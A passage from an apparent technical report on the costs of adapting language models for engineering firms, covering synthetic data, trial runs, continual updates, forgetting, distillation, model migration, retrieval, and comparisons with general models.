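A language model can write examples for a tiny fraction of this price. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that teach small models to use software tools. Each conversation cost about $0.015, including those the team rejected, so 5,000 would cost $75, the price estimated above for one expert example. The team joined up to ten conversations into each of its 5,000 training examples, so the full set may have cost several hundred dollars.

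In this method, a model first uses descriptions of the tools to write a chain of commands in which later commands use the results of earlier ones. It then writes a user request that the chain would satisfy, leaving some intermediate steps unstated. Next, the model tries to work out the commands from the request alone, and the software discards the example if the final commands are missing. The model also generates simulated tool replies and some error messages, and a last pass removes conversations that do not make sense.

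Training on this data raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a standard test of multi-step tool use from 9.3 to 35.5 per cent, but lowered it on a simulated airline service desk from 26 to 23 per cent. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 examples, leaving out the check that works backwards from the request lowered the score on the tool-use test from 28.5 to 25.4 per cent.

No real tool ran at any point, which is a serious limitation for engineering because an invented stress or timing result can be physically wrong, whereas an invented reply from a booking system only has to look plausible. Where a realistic test environment exists, Crouse and colleagues expect a method that uses it to do better than theirs. An engineering firm should therefore use a model to write the requests and its real simulator to produce the results, which adds the cost of simulator time and software licences.

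Generated text also cannot add facts that neither the model nor its input contains. Pak and Barati Farimani's model wrote questions and descriptions for figures from their captions alone. Any detail visible in a figure but missing from its caption could enter the training data only as a guess. The same applies to the details of a private specification if nobody includes it in the prompt.

Some knowledge is missing from the archive. Thomson Reuters employs about 1,500 lawyers who write and edit its legal content, and their published articles are already available for training. Kardos-Nyheim considers the lawyers' reasoning between the first draft and the final article more valuable, including the options they rejected, but the lawyers almost never write it down. Engineering archives have the same gap, because a final drawing rarely shows why the designer abandoned an earlier layout. Only the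 people who made the decision can supply the reason, and some of them will have retired.

Using a stronger model to write the examples may improve them, but it can create a legal problem. Crouse and colleagues chose an open-weight model partly because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build other models. A firm that plans to train on a rented model's answers should have a lawyer read the terms first.

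Somebody who knows the field has to check generated data, and checking it soon costs more than generating it. Suppose an engineer spends five minutes on each of 500 examples drawn at random from 5,000. The check costs about $4,200, compared with $75 to generate the whole set. If the engineer finds no errors, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of the 5,000 examples, or 30, are wrong. If 25 of the 500 are wrong, the other 4,500 probably contain about 225 more, and the firm should fix the generation process before training.

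### Trial runs

Teams rarely find good settings on the first attempt. Tang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A typical run took only two to six hours on one GPU, but all their experiments together used about 2,500 H100-hours, enough for 400 to 1,250 such runs. At CoreWeave's list price, a six-hour run would cost $37 and the full set of experiments $15,400.

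Much of this computing time went on trying combinations of settings. For LoRA, the researchers tried two learning rates, two schedules for lowering the rate and five ranks, which makes 20 runs. For full fine-tuning, they tried three learning rates and two schedules, which makes six more. They repeated all 26 runs for each of nine pairs of model and task, so the search took 234 runs, or roughly 470 to 1,400 GPU-hours. The rest went on testing their own method and on configurations they did not report.

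A firm adapting one model for one purpose has less to compare. If it ran all 26 combinations on its 8-billion-parameter model with its full 2 billion tokens, it would use about 2,050 H100-hours and pay $12,700 at list price. For short runs, the engineers' time could easily cost more than the computing. Four hours on an H100 cost about $25, as much as 15 minutes of an engineer's time. Setting up a run and interpreting the result often take longer than 15 minutes.

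Teams can avoid many of these runs by reusing known settings. In the Baseten study, one learning rate for LoRA worked well at every model size. A team with similar short fine-tuning runs can start from that rate and test only one or two alternatives.

Software can also do the searching. *AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that takes a description of the task, the data and limits such as a budget, and returns an adapted model. The system uses about 100,000 public descriptions of models and datasets to find what has worked before. Language models then propose a method, such as retrieval or LoRA, and other language models criticise the proposal until it fits the data and the budget. This leaves a narrow range of values for each setting.

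The system searches within that range by running training trials on a small sample of the data, a tenth by default. After about three trials, a language model predicts how the score would change if each setting moved up or down. A statistical model combines these predictions with the measured results to choose the next trial. On medical exam questions, the results stopped improving after about five trials. Five trials on a tenth of the data process half as much text as one full run, whereas Tang and colleagues' search took 26 full runs for each pair of model and task.

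Sinha and colleagues report that AutoAdapt adds an average of about 15 minutes and $4 to each task. They also report a 25 per cent relative gain in accuracy over other automated systems, which were free to choose their own models and methods. When every system had to use the same model and method, however, the gains over standard default settings were smaller. AutoAdapt scored 61.3 per cent on the medical questions, compared with 58.1 for the defaults, and 68.3 on programming problems, compared with 68.0. On mathematics it scored 27.8, while a competing system scored 30.0.

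None of the tests involved engineering design. The closest was finding the causes of faults in cloud computing services, where AutoAdapt scored 2.30 and the defaults 2.23, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. The user must also prepare the data. AutoAdapt can save a firm some GPU-hours and remove the need for a tuning specialist, but it doesn't reduce the larger cost of the firm's experts' time.

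### The Thomson Reuters bill

Thomson is a legal model, but its budget is one of the few published that separate the final training run from other development costs. Chen, Parker and colleagues report in *Thomson* that the team started from Qwen3.5-397B and updated all its parameters. The final three-week run cost less than $450,000 in GPU time. They estimate that development cost about $40 million in total, including staff, computing, payments to legal experts and outside vendors, so the final run accounted for about 1 per cent.

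In LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, presents the $450,000 as a sign of what the company's data could achieve on top of an open model. The figure is a misleading guide to what another organisation would pay. According to an interview with Hron described in Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), the work took two years and about 30 scientists and engineers, some of whom joined when Thomson Reuters bought a start-up called Safe Sign. The company also had several trillion tokens of content, more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, and existing search products and tests. The team trained on a mixture of 200 billion tokens.

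Thirty people working for two years, at an assumed $300,000 per person per year including overheads, would cost $18 million, or 45 per cent of the total. The rest would have to cover the experts, the vendors and all the computing before the final run, on a cluster of up to 368 B200 GPUs. Using the whole cluster for a year at CoreWeave's list price of $8.60 per GPU per hour would cost about $28 million, so the company must have paid less or used it for a shorter time.

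Most of the $40 million paid for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Chen and colleagues write that developing the released models took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5, and that later versions could take less. A second model should therefore cost far less than $40 million, although experts will still need to check each new version.

Other companies have avoided part of this work. Lorica reports that Reddit used an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and manages the training infrastructure. A company using such a service can employ fewer specialists in distributed computing, but it still has to choose the data and judge the results.

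### A bill for the mid-sized firm

An engineering firm adapting an 8-billion-parameter model needs far less than the Thomson Reuters budget. If two engineers spend six months gathering and cleaning 2 billion tokens, running the trials and preparing the model for use, their time comes to about 1,800 hours, or $180,000 at $100 an hour. A set of expert examples as large as ChipNeMo's adds $86,400, and ten trial runs of the full training add $5,000 to $11,000.

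The total is about $275,000, of which the final training run is less than 0.5 per cent. Halving the price of GPUs would save the firm a few thousand dollars at most, while cutting the time an expert spends on each example from 45 minutes to 30 would save $28,800.

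## What it costs to keep an adapted model current

The mid-sized engineering firm in the earlier examples would pay about $275,000 for its first adapted model, which would cover nothing newer than the last document in the training corpus. The firm may have to retrain when a standards body issues a new edition, a vendor renames a tool's commands, or a new project brings new specifications. It may also have to retrain because newer base models outperform the one it chose, or because a vendor withdraws that model.

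These changes lead to different costs. A change in the field requires new text, but the firm can keep the model it has. A new base model requires the firm to repeat the whole adaptation, mostly on text it already owns. The cost of a year's upkeep is therefore:

Yearly upkeep = updates × (new data + training + retesting) + migrations × cost of one migration

A migration is a move to a new base model, and includes training on the full corpus, new trial runs and a complete round of tests. The firm decides how many updates to make in a year, but the number of migrations depends partly on the companies that develop base models.

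### Forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, and the loss measures only how well it predicts the text it is training on. When the model trains on a new tool manual, training will therefore make a change that improves its predictions of that manual even if the change also harms its ability to write Python or follow instructions.

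Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chip-design text in three ways. They tested each version on questions about design tools, with a language model grading the answers, and on general tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and Python.

| Training | Chip-design questions | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 70.7 |
| LoRA | 46.8 | 67.1 |
| All parameters | 61.0 | 63.3 |
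| Some upper layers only | 59.7 | 68.0 |

Full training lowered the model's score on the general tests by 7.4 points. Freezing the lowest layers reduced that loss to 2.7 points and lowered the chip-design knowledge score by only 1.3 points. Freezing should also shorten training, as it did in Ko's tests.

With replay, the loss also measures how well the model predicts general or older text. If replay makes up a share ρ of the training mixture, the new text makes up the other 1 − ρ, and the run grows accordingly:

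Training tokens = new tokens ÷ (1 − ρ)

The table shows this applied to the firm's run of 2 billion tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model. Without replay, the run costs about $490 at list price.

| Mixture | Replay share | Extra training tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyGPT | 1.4% | 1.4% | $500 |
| ChipNeMo | 9.2% | 10% | $540 |
| 30 per cent mix | 30% | 43% | $700 |

Replay is cheap at this scale, even when it makes up a large share of the training data, but it is harder to know how much a model needs. Chebbi and Kolade made general text 1.4 per cent of EnergyGPT's corpus to limit forgetting, but their benchmark questions are all about energy, so the results do not show whether this was enough.

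The 30 per cent mix comes from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which describes a method for restoring lost abilities. According to Yiran's notes, training Qwen3-8B on internal documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18 to 43 per cent, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, from 85 to 45. When documents made up 70 per cent of the mixture, the model scored 79 on IFEval but only 36 on the documents. Replay prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned less from the documents.

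A firm may not have the right text to replay, because past training data may be unavailable (*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The best instruction data is proprietary even for open-weight families such as Llama (Deng, Bai and Ren, *ChipAlign*, 2024). Adaptation projects therefore use substitutes such as Wikipedia and public code.

### Retraining on everything or only on new text

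Suppose the firm produces 50 million tokens of new documents each quarter and uses 30 per cent replay. Every quarter, it can either train the original base model on the whole corpus again or train the last version on only the new documents.

| Update | Corpus | Tokens if training on everything | Cost | Tokens if training on new text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 billion | 2.93 billion | $710 | 71 million | $17 |
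| 2 | 2.10 billion | 3.00 billion | $730 | 71 million | $17 |
| 3 | 2.15 billion | 3.07 billion | $750 | 71 million | $17 |
| 4 | 2.20 billion | 3.14 billion | $770 | 71 million | $17 |
| Year | | 12.14 billion | $2,960 | 286 million | $70 |

Training only on new text uses about one fortieth of the computing, but the $2,900 saved would pay for only 29 hours of an engineer's time. Each quarter's replay would contain 21 million tokens, so the model would revisit only about 1 per cent of the firm's own archive, even if every replayed token came from it. If a standard has changed, the old version also stays in the weights, whereas a firm that starts again from the base model can first delete the superseded documents from the corpus.

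A small firm should therefore retrain on everything. The case for this is weaker with a much larger model. Thomson Reuters' final training run cost just under $450,000, so four such runs a year would cost nearly $1.8 million.

Either way, the firm has to add new documents at the right stage. When Liu and colleagues continued pretraining a chat model, they ruined its alignment, meaning its trained ability to respond to requests as a user intends. The same kind of damage occurred in the internal-document experiment with Qwen3-8B, a newer model, although replay prevented most of it. The safer procedure is to keep a copy of the model from before supervised fine-tuning, train that copy on the new documents, and repeat the fine-tuning. Repeating it with as many examples as ChipNeMo used would cost about $280 each time, or 16 times the cost of the pretraining update if the firm trains only on new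 text.

### A separate adapter for each update

A firm can avoid overwriting earlier updates by training a separate LoRA adapter, with its own parameters, on each set of new material. It stores the adapters side by side, and each takes little space.

If a firm has several adapters, the serving software has to choose one for each question. This is easy if each adapter covers one version of a design tool and the engineer states the version. It is much harder if a question involves both an old project's specification and a recently amended clause, because the knowledge is in two separately trained adapters. Adding both to the base model may not work, since they weren't trained to work together.

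Separate adapters also do not prevent forgetting while they are in use. LoRA often causes less forgetting than full training, but it still lowered the score of Li and colleagues' model on the general tests by 3.6 points. Switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly but also removes the new knowledge.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text used for this comparison. To repair a model after an update, the firm would:

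1. Train the model on the new documents in the usual way.
2. Give the updated model general prompts and let it write answers.
3. Run the version from before the update over those answers and record the probabilities it assigns to their tokens.
4. Adjust the updated model to bring its probabilities closer to the recorded ones.

The firm needs only prompts and a copy of the old model, not the developer's original chat data. In Yiran's figures, this step raised the IFEval score of the model trained on 70 per cent documents from 79 to 83, close to the original 85. Its score on the documents also rose, from 36 to 41.

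The extra computing can exceed that of the update itself. In a separate experiment in the same notes, using on-policy distillation to teach mathematics to an 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including those used by the teacher model, compared with 9.6 × 10¹⁹ for the firm's 2-billion-token run. Restoring instruction following might take more or less.

### Self-distillation

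In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid the separate repair stage by using the same model as both teacher and student. For each training example, the student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the question and an expert's answer, and assigns probabilities to the tokens in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they change gradually as the student learns.

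The method works because a model that has an expert's answer in its prompt usually writes a correct answer in its own style. Training the model to match that answer changes its weights less than training it to copy the expert's wording would. On a task of choosing the right software command from a description of its interface, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 42 per cent of cases unaided and in every case with the expert's answer in the prompt.

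The table compares self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, both alone and followed by on-policy distillation. The scores for earlier abilities are averages over six general tests.

| Method | Software commands | Earlier abilities | Chemistry | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.9 | 65.5 | 32.1 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.2 | 56.0 | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then on-policy distillation | 63.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
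| Self-distillation | 70.6 | 65.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on three tasks in sequence, which resembles a series of updates. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task dropped once training moved to the next, but the model kept all three skills when trained with self-distillation.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as many operations as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long, so it would raise the cost of a $280 fine-tuning stage to roughly $1,100. The trained model also sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although its prompt included no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training fixed this.

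Small models do not benefit from self-distillation, because they make poor teachers. In the chemistry test, self-distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion, but did worse at 3 billion. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative for models of this size in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*. A slightly larger model from the same family rewrites each expert answer, the software discards any rewrite that reaches a different result, and the small model trains on the rest with ordinary fine-tuning.

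This method averaged 56.4 on the new tasks across four datasets and three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, compared with 52.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1 for self-distillation. The average on 14 tests of earlier abilities was 42.8 before training, 41.8 after training on the rewritten answers and 40.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. Koh and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 23 different datasets and found that it forgot more when training moved its probabilities further from their starting values. An engineering firm could likewise have a model rewrite its experts' answers before training, provided that someone checks that the numbers and commands are unchanged.

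None of these experiments used engineering documents. The software-command task is the closest, and it tests a short, well-defined skill. Self-distillation also needs questions with answers, which a firm with only manuals and reports would have to generate first.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit forgetting by updating very few parameters at a time. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model has a memory layer with a million slots, in place of one of its ordinary layers. For each token, the layer looks up the 32 most relevant slots in each of four parallel searches. An update then works as follows:

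1. The software counts how often each slot comes up while the model processes the new text.
2. It compares these counts with the slots used in 1,000 batches of general text.
3. It selects the slots that the new text uses heavily and the general text rarely uses.
4. It updates only those slots and freezes the rest of the model.

The team taught the model 1,000 facts, one after another, updating 500 slots at a time. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent with full fine-tuning. These falls are much larger than those Li and colleagues measured, probably because the model was small and each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact.

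Sparse memory finetuning is still a research method that isn't ready for a company's next update. Most open-weight models lack the memory layers it needs, so few firms can use it directly. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. Its score rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning taught the model more but caused clear forgetting.

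### Carrying an adaptation to a new base model

Merging combines the weights of two models without any training. Deng and colleagues at NVIDIA used it to repair a 70-billion-parameter version of ChipNeMo, which knew chip design but often ignored instructions. They combined it with Meta's chat version of the same Llama 2 base model. For each pair of weight matrices, the software rescales both to the same overall size, treats them as points on a sphere, and takes a point on the arc between them:

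W = [sin(λΘ) × W_chip + sin((1 − λ)Θ) × W_chat] ÷ sin Θ

Θ is the angle between the two rescaled matrices, and λ sets how close the result is to the chip model. A λ of 0.6 worked best. The software then restores the original scale.

After merging, the model followed every instruction in 54.3 per cent of IFEval prompts, up from 27.9 per cent and above the chat model's 43.2 per cent. On 39 practical questions from NVIDIA's hardware engineers, its score rose from 66.75 to 74.25 out of 100. Multiple-choice scores on chip design stayed about the same. The merge took 43 minutes on an ordinary 48-core processor, so a firm could repeat it after every update at almost no cost. However, both models must have the same architecture, so a firm cannot use merging to move to a new generation with different layers.

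A firm may be able to reuse its old training when a developer releases a new version with the same architecture. It subtracts the old base model's weights from those of its adapted model and adds the difference to the new base model:

New adapted model ≈ new base model + (old adapted model − old base model)

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.0 in Turkish, then added the resulting change in weights to the chat version of Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0's. In Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 already outscored the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, the same method lowered its score slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3 per cent.

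The method fails when the two base models differ too much. The same team tested it on snapshots from the pretraining of a single model, OLMo 2. Adding the difference from a nearby snapshot raised the final model's score on school mathematics from 65.5 to 77.1 per cent, slightly above the 75.5 from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the difference from a much earlier snapshot lowered the score to 17.3. The transfer may not work, but testing it takes little computing, so a firm can try it before retraining.

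New model generations often change too much for either method. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied how to move personal adapters between models on phones. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the number of layers fell from 36 to 32, three quarters of the layers switched to a different kind of attention, and the vocabulary grew from 151,936 tokens to 248,320. An adapter for the old model therefore has no matching matrices in much of the new one. Copying an adapter can reduce accuracy even when the architecture stays the same. After an update that changed only Qwen3-4B's weights, a copied adapter was 7.2 percentage points less accurate at tagging films and got 23 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong.

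One solution is to run the old adapted model on stored inputs and train a new adapter, on the new base model, to reproduce its outputs. In a test that involved choosing among 15 film tags, accuracy came within 1.7 points of retraining on the users' original tags. This could help a firm that has kept its engineers' questions but lost the approved answers. However, the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes, and writing a design script is much harder than choosing a film tag.

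In the two Qwen upgrades, retraining on the original tags produced models 2.3 to 2.4 points more accurate than the ones they replaced. An engineering firm should therefore keep its cleaned corpus, expert examples and tests, so that it can adapt any later model without depending on the previous model's weights.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

Firms that fine-tune a rented model have less control over migration. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

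GPT-4.1 and the models fine-tuned from it will shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs and 21 months after GPT-4.1's version date. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then customers won't be able to start a self-serve job to adapt it. They can instead put their examples in the prompt, build a retrieval system, negotiate dedicated capacity for the old model or move to another supplier.

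Customers also have little time to switch models. OpenAI lists the notice date for GPT-4.1 as 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown, though its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It also set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its hosted evaluation tools, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them too.

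A firm with an open-weight model does not face such deadlines. A training service may drop the model, as Tinker did with Llama, but the firm can take the weights elsewhere. The firm can therefore wait to migrate until a newer model does better on the firm's own tests.

Lorica reports that C3 AI, a business software company, has repeated its adaptation process over five generations as stronger open models appeared. C3 AI credits a small data-science group, which could draw on the company's code, documentation, feedback from live use and internal tests. All of these can carry over between generations, so each repetition should cost much less than the first adaptation, though the company still has to pay for training and testing each time.

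### When updating the document index is enough

Many changes in a field do not require retraining. With retrieval, the firm can replace the old edition of a standard in its index with the new one the same day. *Chat3GPP* (2025) uses this approach for mobile network standards because they change often and retraining is expensive. Its index works with a general model that has had no telecommunications training.

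The computing cost is negligible. Indexing 50 million tokens with a 300-million-parameter model would take an H100 about 90 seconds and cost about 15 cents. The firm still has to find the documents, check the rights and record which version is in force.

Retrieval can also add a few new facts more reliably than training. Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after their model's training. After continued pretraining on the articles, the model answered only 9 per cent of questions fully correctly. It answered 89 per cent correctly after self-distillation on generated questions and answers, and 91 per cent without training when given the right article with each question, though a real retrieval system would sometimes fetch the wrong one.

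To decide between updating the index and retraining, the firm can take some questions affected by the change, put the correct passages in the prompt by hand, and check the model's answers. If they are right, updating the index is enough. If they are wrong even with the correct passages, the firm should consider training. C3 AI had this problem with its proprietary type system, for which a model using retrieval alone passed 11 per cent of its coding tests.

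Earlier training can make a retrieval index less useful. Before Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chip-design text, supplying a correct passage raised its accuracy from 24.5 to 31.8 per cent. After this continued pretraining, a correct passage lowered accuracy from 48.2 to 42.7 per cent, because the model relied on its weights rather than the passage. After a further round of training with retrieved passages, a correct passage raised accuracy again, from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent. A firm that plans to train once and then update only the index should include this further round in its initial training. It should also test the model on questions whose answers differ between the old and new versions of a standard, since the model may have learned the old answer.

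### A year's upkeep for the mid-sized firm

The table applies the upkeep formula to two plans. In the first, the firm retrains on its whole corpus every quarter. In the second, it updates only the index each quarter and trains once a year, when it migrates to a new base model. The assumed hours, at $100 each, are 60 per quarter for preparing documents, 40 for testing a retrained model or 10 for testing a new index, and 200 for a migration. The migration also includes ten trial runs and about $1,000 for the final training.

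| Cost | Retrain every quarter | Update the index every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| New documents | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Quarterly training, including fine-tuning | $4,100 | $0 |
| Quarterly testing | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| One migration | $26,000–32,000 | $26,000–32,000 |
| Total | $70,000–76,000 | $54,000–60,000 |

With quarterly retraining, yearly upkeep costs about a quarter as much as the first model. Using the index instead saves about $16,000, mostly because the firm has less to test. A second migration in the same year would cancel that saving.

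Neither plan includes the cost of replacing expert examples that go out of date. If a vendor changes its commands, the model may learn usage that no longer works from scripts that engineers wrote for the training set. At $75 per example, replacing a quarter of a set like ChipNeMo's 480 script examples would cost another $9,000.

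## When an adapted model beats a general one on quality and cost

The mid-sized engineering firm in the earlier examples would spend about $275,000 on its first adapted model and more than $50,000 a year on keeping it current. That is worth paying only if the model's answers are better than those of a general model with retrieval, or equally good for less money. In published tests, adapted models do better on proprietary software and on narrow, repetitive tasks. General models do better where the knowledge is public or the tasks vary. On cost alone, an adapted model needs a very large number of queries to pay for itself, but clearly better answers can justify it at a much lower volume.

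### ChipNeMo against larger general models

Liu and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter ChipNeMo against Llama 2 70B, a general model more than five times as large. With retrieval, ChipNeMo scored 7.4 out of 10 on engineers' questions, the same as the larger model. It wrote better Tcl scripts for the timing tool, but the larger model wrote better summaries of bug reports. A likely reason is that a bug report contains the facts needed for its summary, while writing a script requires commands the model must have learned.

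In a later version of the study, the team also adapted the 70-billion-parameter model and compared it with GPT-4, the leading general model of 2023. The adapted model answered engineers' questions better than GPT-4, with or without retrieval, but GPT-4 did better on all three bug-report tasks: writing a technical summary, writing a summary for managers and suggesting who should fix the bug.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B knew Python well but wrote almost no correct scripts for NVIDIA's in-house Python tool. They mainly lacked knowledge of the tool's commands. Retrieval can supply this, as the earlier test with hand-picked documentation showed for Llama 2 70B.

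### Training, retrieval or both

The ChipNeMo tests also compare models of the same size with adaptation, retrieval, both or neither. On engineers' questions, scored out of 7, retrieval alone raised Llama 2 70B's score by 2.05 points and adaptation alone by 3.31. Using both raised it the most, by about 3.9. Retrieval alone therefore gave much of the improvement that adaptation did.

Newer studies rarely compare adapted and general models on both quality and cost, and the results of some don't fully support their conclusions. For *HPC-LLM*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA to answer questions about using supercomputers, such as how to submit a job or request a GPU. They gave every model retrieved passages and scored 1,000 answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The adapted model scored 0.831 and the general Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.832.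 Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that adaptation can make up for a model's smaller size.

Shahin and Alsmadi's results undermine this conclusion. In the same run, the unadapted Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 0.845, and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.833. HPC-LLM came last in this run and in an earlier one. The scores also seem to measure how similar each answer is to the question rather than to a correct answer, since Shahin and Alsmadi attribute the low word overlap to good answers sharing few words with the questions. They did not test Llama 3.1 8B without the training, so the effect of adaptation is unknown.

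Studies in other engineering fields reached opposite results, partly because they trained on different material. In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing*, experts compared answers to 200 questions about 3D printing. They judged the answers with retrieval more accurate than the unaided model's in 75.5 per cent of cases, but those from the QLoRA-trained model more accurate in only 5.6 per cent. However, the team trained on raw text with no example answers, at a thousandth of the learning rate that O'Neill and colleagues recommend for LoRA. The experiment therefore shows only that one poor training method failed.

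Training a smaller model did better than adding retrieval to a larger one in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), which tested models on questions about Japanese-style technical standards for river and sediment control. A general 20-billion-parameter model scored 2.29. Retrieval from a database of linked facts raised its score by 0.33, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained with QLoRA scored 2.92 and answered three times as fast. The comparison lacks scores for the smaller model before training and for training and retrieval together, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from training.

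*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) used a better design, comparing a general and a medically trained 4-billion-parameter model, each with and without retrieval, on the same exam questions. Medical training helped significantly, but retrieval did not. The result may not carry over to engineering, but an engineering firm could use the same design with its own questions.

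A general model may also reason well enough but lack the facts. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), three small general models each diagnosed at least 90 per cent of network faults correctly, but scored below 60 per cent when recalling details of telecoms specifications from memory. A firm with this problem should try retrieval first.

Fine-tuning sometimes improves results on tasks that don't need a language model. In *MCERF* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4o on an engineering rulebook improved its score for quoting rules by 41 per cent, largely by teaching it the required format. Ordinary software could find a rule by its number and copy it exactly.

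### Frontier models on engineering tests

Three studies from 2026 compared adapted models with recent general ones in ocean engineering, telecoms and chip design. The table shows an adapted model and the best general model from each test.

| Test | Adapted model | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean engineering simulations | OceanCoder (8B) | 51.4% | ChatGPT-6 Sol | 7.8% |
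| Telecoms, average of six tests | TelecomGPT-R1 (27B) | 89.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% |
| Circuit code, VerilogEval | CodeV-R1 | 68.8% | GPT-5.4 | 82.1% |
| Circuit code, newer and harder modules | CodeV-R1 | 45.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2% |

The ocean engineering result is the strongest case for adaptation. In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs for OrcaFlex, commercial software that simulates moorings, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. Experts designed 120 starting cases, and software varied their dimensions and conditions to produce 12,000 checked examples. After QLoRA training and a short round of reinforcement learning, the model completed 51.4 per cent of 665 new tasks. Neither the unadapted model nor a general Qwen model with 235 billion parameters completed any.

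More than nine in ten of OceanCoder's correct programs came from the tasks that most resembled its training examples. These tasks changed only the values in a known procedure, such as water depth or wave height, and OceanCoder completed 88.8 per cent of them. It completed 11.3 per cent of tasks in which the structure changed, for instance because a mooring line had an extra segment, and 3.5 per cent of tasks based on documented engineering cases. For some of the tasks that changed only values, a firm could write a conventional script with blanks for those values.

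The test also gave the general model less help than it would have in practice. Every model had one attempt and could not run its program to find and correct errors. An engineer could give ChatGPT-6 Sol the OrcaFlex manual, a working example and access to the simulator. More than a quarter of its programs already ran without errors, although most of those did not meet the task's requirements.

In telecoms, *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) reports that its adapted model averaged 89.6 per cent on seven industry tests, 14 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. One test isn't comparable because the adapted model answered an easier version of questions about tables, and without it the lead is just under ten points. AT&T's adapted model did as well as TelecomGPT-R1 on the other six tests, averaging 90.0 per cent, though it has only 8.3 billion parameters, less than a third as many.

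TelecomGPT-R1 needed reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning to beat Gemini. Its base model averaged 60.7 per cent on the six comparable tests. Fine-tuning on 92,380 worked examples raised the average to 78.9 per cent, slightly below Gemini's, and reinforcement learning then added 11 percentage points. The largest gain was in diagnosing network faults, where the training used a fixed set of rules. A program could apply such rules directly, or an engineer could include them in a general model's prompt.

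The same study gives some support to retrieval. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote training examples for TelecomGPT-R1, had to explain which standards group was responsible for a given topic. Even when given the right answer, they produced a valid explanation for only about half of the questions. When the software added the missing fact to the prompt, they produced one for every question. A retrieval system would have to find that fact by itself, but the general models could use it when given it.

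General models have the advantage in writing Verilog, for which public examples are plentiful. In *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 beat two models trained specifically for circuit design, both on VerilogEval and on a second established test. But on a new set of harder modules, the adapted model CodeV-R1 scored 45.4 per cent, ahead of the general Qwen3.5-397B at 39.1.

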